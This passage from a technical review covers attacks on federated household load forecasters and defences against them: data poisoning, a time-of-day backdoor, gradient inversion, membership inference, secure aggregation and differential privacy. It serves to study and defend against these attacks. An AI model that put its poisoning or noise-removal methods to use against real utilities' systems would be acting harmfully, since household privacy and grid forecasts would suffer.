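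| Forecast | Scale 0.3, noise | Scale 0.3, learned | Scale 0.9, noise | Scale 0.9, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load | +4% | +20% | +20% | +46% |
| Solar | +10% | +41% | +41% | +131% |
| Net demand | +7% | +25% | +27% | +27% |

The paper's headline figure, a 131% rise in error, is for solar forecasts under the largest changes. The error in load forecasts rose less. The researchers think this may be because homes' consumption varies so much that one home's false pattern transfers poorly to another. The learned attack on net demand did more harm at a scale of 0.6 (a 49% rise in error) than at 0.9, so individual figures are probably unreliable.

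The test is unusually favourable to the attacker because half of the participants are malicious, and Zhang and colleagues note that many defences are designed for fewer than half. The attack is also odd because, according to the paper's formulas, the attacker changes the inputs but leaves the readings to be forecast unchanged. This is close to adversarial training with a very large perturbation budget, which teaches a model to rely less on past load. An attacker who falsified the targets or sent made-up parameters might do far more damage.

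The researchers also tested a backdoor, an attack meant to do harm only under certain conditions. The attacker altered only readings between 10:30 and 12:30, to spoil forecasts for those two hours. In that window, the error for honest homes rose by up to 48% for solar, but by only 9% to 14% for load. Outside the window, load forecasts were about 2% to 5% worse, so a check of overall accuracy might miss the attack, but solar forecasts were up to 25% worse, which would be easier to notice. Because the trigger is a time of day, it fires every day, and a real attacker would probably prefer a rarer condition, such as a holiday or a heatwave.

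Sievers and colleagues then tried three defences against the poisoning attack at scale 0.9, separately and together:

| Defence | Load, noise | Load, learned | Solar, noise | Solar, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +20% | +46% | +41% | +131% |
| Groups of five homes | +3% | +1% | +19% | +35% |
| Weighted averaging | +17% | +4% | +17% | +2% |
| Retraining at home | −11% | −11% | −1% | −2% |
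| All three | −17% | −17% | +2% | +1% |

Larger groups dilute the attacker's influence, since the attacker is now one participant in five. Weighted averaging gives less weight to updates that forecast poorly on validation data. In retraining, each honest home continues training the shared model on its own readings.

The negative figures mean that the defended forecasts were more accurate than those of the original federated model with no attacker present. Retraining and larger groups probably improve forecasts without an attack too, so the figures don't show that the defences removed the attack's effect. Testing that would require a defended model that nobody attacked, and the study doesn't include one. The retrained load forecasts had almost identical errors after both attacks (0.1023 and 0.1027), which suggests that retraining largely overwrote the shared model. A comparison with forecasters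 trained entirely at home would show whether these homes gained much from sharing a model.

Retraining at home also worked against the backdoor, bringing load forecast error in the window to about 4% below the unattacked level. Weighted averaging didn't help, because a model that is wrong for only two hours a day still has a low average error.

### Hiding updates and inspecting them

Secure aggregation protects against gradient inversion by hiding each home's update from the server. The meters add random numbers to their updates that cancel out in the total. Suppose homes A, B and C want to send 2, 5 and 8. Each pair agrees on a secret number: 30 for A and B, 40 for A and C, and 10 for B and C. The first home in each pair adds the number and the second subtracts it. A sends $2 + 30 + 40 = 72$, B sends $5 - 30 + 10 = -15$ and C sends $8 - 40 - 10 = -42$. The server can't work out any one home's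 update from these three numbers, but they add up to 15, so it still gets the correct average of 5.

The attack by Xia and colleagues needs an individual update, so they exclude systems with secure aggregation from its scope. Loosely mixing updates is not enough to stop it, though, as the reconstructions were nearly as good when they blended a client's update, weighted at 75%, with the average of four others.

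Secure aggregation still leaves information about the readings in the average. If ten meters each take one training step on 16 examples, the average of their gradients equals the gradient of one batch of 160. Secure aggregation therefore protects the readings as much as a larger batch would, and it also prevents the server from telling which home a recovered example came from. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi point out that secure aggregation alone doesn't prevent membership inference, so designers typically combine it with differential privacy, which adds noise.

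Hiding individual updates from the server also helps a poisoner. When the ten meters send nine 5s and a 55, a server that sees every update can use the median of 5 and ignore the attacker. This is an example of robust aggregation, which limits the influence of outlying updates. A server using secure aggregation sees only the total of 100 and can't tell that one meter sent more than half of it. Encrypting updates in transit doesn't prevent poisoning, as Sievers and colleagues note, because the attacker's meter encrypts its false update like every other meter.

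In load forecasting, robust aggregation can filter out honest homes whose updates resemble an attacker's. For example, a home whose resident works nights will send an unusual update, and a median will ignore it along with the false ones. The shared forecaster may then work worst for the households with the least common routines.

A utility can avoid the conflict by using defences that don't require inspecting individual updates. Of the three that Sievers and colleagues tested, larger groups and retraining at home qualify. Weighted averaging doesn't, because each update has to be scored. If the server does the scoring, it needs household data to test on, which federated learning was supposed to make unnecessary. If each meter reports its own score, an attacker can falsify it.

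Another compromise is to hide individual updates within groups and compare the groups. Suppose a utility puts 100 meters into ten groups of ten, uses secure aggregation inside each group, and takes the median of the ten group averages. The utility sees only the average update from each group of ten homes, and one attacker can spoil only one average. But six attackers in different groups, just 6% of the meters, control most of the averages and therefore the median. Smaller groups would make the system harder to poison but each home easier to expose.

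A third approach splits each update between two servers. A meter with an update of 55 could send 80 to one server and −25 to the other, and the servers could jointly calculate whether the update is an outlier without either having the full value. Such methods, called multi-party computation, already appear in load forecasting research, including a 2024 scheme by Dong and colleagues that Sievers and colleagues list among earlier work. They take much more computation and communication than plain averaging, and the two servers must belong to organisations that won't collude.

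Meters could also send less by reporting only whether each parameter should go up or down, as +1 or −1. The server needs only the sum of these votes (nine up and one down give 8), which secure aggregation can provide, and an attacker gets one vote like everyone else. Votes also reveal less about the readings. When Meijer and colleagues reduced updates to signs, the TS-Inverse attack failed on a network where it had previously reconstructed readings almost perfectly. The protection is partial, because an older attack, which learns to reconstruct readings from examples of such updates, still got errors of 0.32 for the past day and 0.18 for the next. Secure aggregation also hides each vote behind random numbers, so an attacker could submit a vote of 50. To prevent this, each meter would have to attach a cryptographic proof that its hidden vote is +1 or −1, which is extra computation for an inexpensive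 device.

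## Noise added to protect household data

Secure aggregation hides each home's update, but the finished load forecaster can still reveal whose readings trained it. Differential privacy limits this leak by setting a mathematical bound on how much one record, or one person's data, can change what a computation releases. Only a partly random computation can meet this bound, so engineers add noise to the readings, the training or the output.

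Let $M$ be the computation, for example the training of a forecaster, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. $M$ is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

The privacy budget is $\varepsilon$, and a smaller value protects better. When $\delta$ is zero, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ means that no result can be more than about 1.1 times as likely with the record as without it. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the factor is 2.7, and at $\varepsilon = 8$ it is about 3,000, which rules out very little. $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, often at most one divided by the number of people in the data. The guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows, and later processing of the result cannot weaken it.

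### The limit on membership inference

Suppose an attacker flags a record as training data whenever the trained forecaster falls in some set $S$. If the record was in the data, the chance of a flag is the true-positive rate. If it wasn't, the chance is the false-positive rate. Putting both into the definition gives

$$\text{true-positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate} + \delta$$

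With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, an attacker with a 1% false-positive rate can find at most $2.718 \times 1\% \approx 2.7\%$ of the training records. In the earlier example of 10,000 households, 100 of them in the training data, such an attacker flags 99 non-members and at most about three members. The limit applies to every membership attack, including future ones. But when $\varepsilon$ is above about 4.6, the limit allows an attacker with the same false-positive rate to find nearly every member.

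### Noisy training

The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee changes ordinary training in a few places. Schuchardt, Dalirrooyfard and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Amplification by Structured Subsampling for Deep Differentially Private Time Series Forecasting*, adapt it to forecasting. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of training examples.
2. Calculate the gradient for each example separately. If its length (the square root of the sum of its squares) is more than a limit $C$, shrink it to length $C$.
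3. Add up the gradients, add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every parameter's total, and divide by the batch size.
4. Update the model and add the step's privacy cost to a running total.

Clipping caps the influence of any one example, and the noise hides the influence that remains. In the federated example with two readings, a meter sent the gradient $(-0.2, -0.08, -0.24)$, and the server recovered the readings, 0.4 and 1.2 kWh, by division. With $C = 0.1$, clipping shrinks the three numbers to about $-0.062$, $-0.025$ and $-0.074$, and division still gives 0.4 and 1.2. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is larger in magnitude than any of the three numbers, so after step 3 division no longer recovers the readings.

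The simplest way to calculate the total privacy loss from noisy training is to add up the privacy budgets of all the steps. More accurate formulas account for the fact that the steps are unlikely to all leak as much as they could. Training on random batches also reduces the total, since most steps don't use a given record. The survey *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) credits Ustundag Soykan and colleagues with applying noisy training to load forecasting from smart meter data.

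### One household, thousands of windows

The definition limits the effect of changing one record, so the protection depends on what counts as a record. In the membership experiments by Johansson and colleagues, each electricity customer supplied 14,881 overlapping training windows. If noisy training protects single windows with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, then changing $k$ windows can multiply the probability of any training outcome by up to $e^{k}$. An attack with a 1% false positive rate can then have a true positive rate of at most 2.7% for a customer with one window and 20% for a customer with three. There is no useful limit for five windows, and so none for a customer with 14,881.

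The noise does not protect even a single hour of data, because one reading can appear in up to 120 windows. Each window holds 100 past readings and 20 to predict, so the same reading is an input in some windows and a forecast target in others.

Schuchardt and colleagues distinguish event-level privacy, which covers a short stretch of a series, from user-level privacy, which covers every step to which a person contributed. For a household, event-level privacy might hide what happened on one evening, while user-level privacy could hide that the household took part.

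They also calculate how much random sampling helps. A window drawn at random from a customer's 15,000 hours of data has about a 0.8% chance of containing a particular hour, so protecting a single hour takes less noise. This doesn't help protect a whole household, because every window drawn from its series is its own data. The household benefits only from the chance that training skips its series in a given step. Schuchardt and colleagues found that drawing one window from each of many series gives better privacy than drawing several windows from a few.

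To protect whole households, a utility can sum the gradients from all of a home's time windows in a batch and clip the sum, so that the home counts as one record. In federated learning, the update a meter sends is already such a sum.

A privacy budget means little without a statement of what it protects. In March 2025 NIST published the final version of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues.

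### The 2018 load forecasting study

In *The Influence of Differential Privacy on Short Term Electric Load Forecasting*, Eibl, Grassal and colleagues (2018) added noise to the training data rather than to the gradients. They used 38,070 hours of load from 20 zones of a US grid. In their design, each meter adds a small random amount to its reading, and the amounts in a zone sum to noise from a Laplace distribution. The energy company sees only the noisy zone totals.

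The company always knows the region's total load, so it can forecast that total without zone data. Zone data is useful only if forecasting each zone and adding up the results gives a smaller error. The table shows the reduction in error for three methods from a 2012 forecasting competition, with negative figures where zone data made the forecast worse. The last two columns show how confident an attacker who starts from even odds could become, at most, that a certain household contributed. These figures are based on a maximum household load of either 15.36 kW, the highest hourly demand in another smart meter dataset, or 48 kW, the most that a German home's connection allows.

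| Typical noise per zone and hour | Linear regression | Competition winner | Runner-up | Attacker's confidence, 15.36 kW | Attacker's confidence, 48 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.80% | −1.5% | −16.8% | – | – |
| 10 MW | 7.98% | −17.6% | −10.5% | 87% | 100% |
| 56 MW | 5.94% | −433% | −6.5% | 58% | 74% |
| 100 MW | 3.10% | −1,085% | −2.8% | 54% | 64% |

With 56 MW of noise, the regression kept about three quarters of its gain. It fits one model per zone to all 38,070 hours, so most of the noise averages out. The competition winner fits 3,840 small models to small slices of the data, and its error rose to more than five times that of the direct forecast. The runner-up improved with some noise but never beat its own direct forecast.

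Eibl and colleagues wanted to keep the attacker's confidence below 60% and conclude that 56 MW of noise does this. The conclusion depends on the 15.36 kW cap. A home with an 11 kW car charger and electric heating might exceed the cap and would then get less protection than promised. Under the 48 kW cap, even 100 MW of noise leaves the attacker's confidence at 64%.

With 56 MW of noise and the 15.36 kW cap, each hour has a privacy loss of 0.00027. Over 38,070 hours, simple addition gives a total of about 10, which means almost no protection, while the better formula that Eibl and colleagues use gives 0.32. The total grows as the meters keep reporting. After about four more years with the same noise, it would reach about 0.46, and the attacker's confidence would pass 60%.

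### Results from 2024 to 2026

Recent studies use neural networks and noisy training, but few give a clear figure for how much accuracy a load forecaster loses under household-level protection. Schuchardt and colleagues' main results are for road traffic, which has daily and weekly cycles much like those of load. The table gives the continuous ranked probability score, which measures the error of a forecast range (lower is better), with $\delta = 10^{-7}$.

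| Forecaster | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 2$ | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0.207 | 0.195 | 0.193 | 0.136 |
| DeepAR (recurrent) | 0.157 | 0.145 | 0.142 | 0.124 |
| iTransformer | 0.211 | 0.193 | 0.188 | 0.135 |
| DLinear | 0.204 | 0.192 | 0.188 | 0.140 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the error rose by 27% for DeepAR and by about half for the others. All four still beat a forecast that repeats the previous cycle, which scored 0.251. But these budgets protect only a single time step of a single series, so protecting an entire series would need more noise.

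Tight privacy budgets can also greatly increase forecast error. *Differentially private federated learning for localized control of infectious disease dynamics* (2025) forecast infections by county with a MAPE of about 69% at $\varepsilon = 1$, close to 2,000% at a stricter setting and over 13,000% at the strictest. In *Communication-robust and Privacy-safe Distributed Estimation for Heterogeneous Community-level Behind-the-meter Solar Power Generation* (2024), which estimates the output of household solar panels, the error rose markedly once the budget for each round of federated training fell below 0.005. When a communication failure stops a round, the system saves the unspent budget for later rounds, which reduces the error.

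The closest recent work on load is *IntraShuffler* (Riya, Kotevska and Sun, 2026), which trained federated forecasters on data from London homes, US homes and a large set of buildings. On the buildings data, with plain averaging of noisy updates, the root mean squared error was 0.442 for an LSTM and 0.409 for the pretrained model TimesFM. The main results compare noisy models with one another, so they don't show how much the noise reduced accuracy. The privacy budgets, between 0.5 and 8, apply to each round separately. With 20 of 200 clients taking part in each of 50 rounds, a typical home takes part in five, so at a budget of 8 per round, simple addition gives a total of 40.

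### Why noise needs many homes

The noise must be large enough to hide the largest contribution one household could make, which doesn't depend on the number of households, while the useful signal grows with each household added.

Suppose a utility publishes the total hourly consumption of a group of homes and assumes that no home uses more than 15.36 kWh in an hour. The London homes mentioned earlier averaged 0.42 kWh an hour. The table shows the typical error the noise adds to the total if the utility uses a privacy budget of 1 for a single hour or spreads it over every hour of a year (with $\delta = 10^{-6}$).

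| Homes in the total | One hour published | Every hour of a year published |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 18,300% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 183% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004% | 1.8% |

A forecaster can do better than the figures in the last column because it fits patterns across thousands of hours and averages out some of the noise, as the regression did in 2018. But the noise affects forecasts for a transformer station that serves 100 homes much more than forecasts for a region.

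The same arithmetic applies to noisy training, where the total noise also grows with the number of parameters in the model. The simplest network that Meijer and colleagues attacked has 16,600 parameters. If the server adds noise with a standard deviation of $C$ to every parameter's total, the noise vector has a length of about $\sqrt{16{,}600} \times C \approx 129\,C$. Averaged over 20 homes, that is $6.4\,C$, while the average of the clipped updates can't be longer than $C$. With 2,000 homes, the noise shrinks to $0.064\,C$. If each home adds the full noise to its own update because it doesn't trust the server, the noise in the average is about 4.5 times as large for 20 homes.

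One remedy is to share fewer parameters. Bose, Zhang and Kim (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving Load Forecasting via Personalized Model Obfuscation*, keep some layers of the forecaster at each meter and add noise only to the shared layers. Another is to recruit more clients. In the simulations of *Private Federated Learning for High-dimensional Time Series* (2026), the estimation error fell as the number of clients grew, but under tight privacy budgets the shared model could do worse than a model that one client fitted alone. One of those simulations used $\delta = 0.1$, a very loose setting that adds ten percentage points to the limit on an attacker's true positive rate.

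### What noise does against poisoned records

A poisoned record is a changed record, so the inequality also limits what it can do to the model. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, worked out the consequence. Let $J$ be the attacker's expected distance from their goal, for example the average gap between the trained model's forecasts and forecasts that are 500 MW too low. If $\delta = 0$ and the attacker changes $k$ records,

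$$J(\text{poisoned data}) \ge e^{-k\varepsilon}\,J(\text{clean data})$$

The proof changes the records one at a time. Each change can shrink the expected distance by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so $k$ changes can shrink it by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$.

Suppose the distance to the attacker's goal is 500 MW on clean data and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. One poisoned record can't reduce the distance below 452 MW, and halving it takes at least seven. Ten records could reduce it to 184 MW, and 50 to about 3 MW, which is almost no protection. At $\varepsilon = 1$, one record could reduce the distance as much as ten could at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. If $\delta$ is above zero, enough poisoned records might reach the goal exactly.

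These figures are the most an attacker could achieve, and real attacks may achieve less. Ma, Zhu and Hsu designed attacks on private learners that worked once the attacker could change enough records, but fell short of the theoretical limit. They attacked fairly simple learners, not neural forecasters.

Overlapping windows cause the same problem here as they do for privacy. One falsified meter can corrupt thousands of windows, so a guarantee for single windows barely limits its effect. With a guarantee for households, $k$ is the number of dishonest homes. In the federated test by Sievers and colleagues, ten of the 20 homes were dishonest, so with a household budget of 1 the limit would allow a factor of about 22,000. *A Secure Federated Learning Framework for Residential Short Term Load Forecasting* (Husnoo, Anwar and colleagues, 2022) reports that a differentially private framework resisted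 several kinds of malicious client better than ordinary federated training did.

### Why it doesn't help at forecast time

Clipping and noise during training do not limit an evasion attack. They make the parameters insensitive to any one training record, but the trained forecaster is still a fixed function of its inputs, and clipping does not restrict the gradient with respect to those inputs. Ma, Zhu and Hsu note that earlier defences based on differential privacy cover altered inputs, but these defences have to randomise each prediction, much as randomised smoothing does. An operator worried about false weather data would also need such a method or adversarial training.

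Schuchardt and colleagues point out that adding noise during training protects the training series when someone releases the model or its forecasts for other series. However, a forecast made from a household's own latest readings can still reveal those readings. For example, a forecaster that copies the reading from the same hour last week reveals that reading exactly.

### Noise in the meter readings

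Some schemes protect readings before they leave the home, so that nobody can use them to tell when a kettle is on or the house is empty. In *DPNCT* (2021), each meter adds random noise to its reading. The utility groups the meters and subtracts each group's total noise to get an accurate total. For billing, each meter adds up its noise over a period and subtracts the sum from its readings in the next period.

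The forecast for a neighbourhood then loses no accuracy, but the exact total contains no noise and protects households only by combining their readings. Buescher, Boukoros and colleagues (2017) warn in *Two Is Not Enough* that totals over small groups leak more personal data, even when the cryptography that hides the individual readings is sound.

A home battery can hide appliance use by charging and discharging to change the home's draw from the grid. The meter still records the true draw, so bills and grid totals stay correct, but a forecaster for that home has to predict the battery's behaviour as well as the residents'. *Differential Privacy Techniques for Cyber Physical Systems* (2018), a survey, lists schemes of this kind from 2014 and 2017.

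An attacker who knows about the noise can average it away. Suppose a household uses an extra 0.5 kWh at breakfast every day, and the meter adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1 kWh to each reading. The noise hides the extra use on any one morning, but averaging over 100 mornings reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.1 kWh, which makes the extra use clear. This doesn't break differential privacy, because the cumulative privacy loss already accounts for repeated readings. However, a privacy budget that looks strict for one reading may be loose for a routine repeated over many days.

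Forecasters do the same averaging. A model that learns one home's breakfast peak from noisy readings has recovered the routine that the noise was supposed to hide, so a single home can't have both a good forecast and a hidden routine. The noise also makes falsified readings harder to detect, because an operator who expects random errors can't easily treat them as a warning sign.

### Attackers who adapt to noisy updates

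Riya and colleagues tested an attacker who adapts to noise in federated updates. Each home chose its own privacy budget, and the server used the budgets to give noisier updates less weight, so it knew how much noise each update contained. It trained a neural network on artificial pairs of clean and noisy gradients to remove some of the noise. It then used another model, trained on older data, to guess what kind of household had sent the update, such as one active by day or by night.

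Removing noise raised the similarity between the noisy and true gradients from 0.12 to 0.45, where 1 means that they point the same way. The share of updates that the server could match to the same home in another round rose from 18% to 76%. Its guesses about household behaviour were right 78% of the time, but the risk depended heavily on the budget:

| Home's budget per round | Correct guesses | With parameter shuffling |
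|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 41% | 32% |
| Above 1, up to 4 | 63% | 34% |
| Above 4 | 81% | 36% |

The last column shows the defence that Riya and colleagues propose. A separate computer groups homes with similar budgets and, for each parameter, shuffles the values among the homes in the group. The sums don't change, so the forecaster was about as accurate as with ordinary shuffling of whole updates, but no single update describes one home. The defence needs a shuffler that doesn't collude with the server, and it adds no protection for a home that is alone in its group. The attacker in this test also didn't adapt the attack to the shuffling. Riya and colleagues argue that there are too many combinations to unscramble the values, but an attacker might not need to unscramble them all.

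Tests like this are uncommon in energy research. Meijer and colleagues note that two earlier studies of private federated forecasting compared privacy budgets and accuracy without running any attacks.

### Noise in the forecasts

A company could also leave training unchanged and add noise to each forecast, to make it harder to tell which records the model was trained on. For classifiers, a defence called MemGuard adds an adversarial perturbation to the model's scores to fool the attacker's membership test. Song and Mittal broke MemGuard and one other defence with simple attacks.

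The earlier example with normally distributed errors shows the trade-off for a forecaster. With standard deviations of 4% on training records and 6% on new ones, the attacker's advantage was 0.19. If the company adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 6% to every forecast, the standard deviations of the errors rise to 7.2% and 8.5%, and the advantage falls to 0.08. Errors on new records are then about 40% larger, and the attacker still does better than guessing.

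An attacker can also send the same query many times. If the noise is fresh each time, averaging 100 answers cuts it tenfold. The company could return the same noisy forecast for the same input, but the attacker could change the input slightly between queries and average the answers. Even one answer per window may be enough against a household with thousands of windows. To get a privacy guarantee, the company would have to clip each record's influence on the forecast, count every answered query against the privacy budget and stop answering when the budget ran out, which would be hard to accept for a forecaster that has to run every hour.
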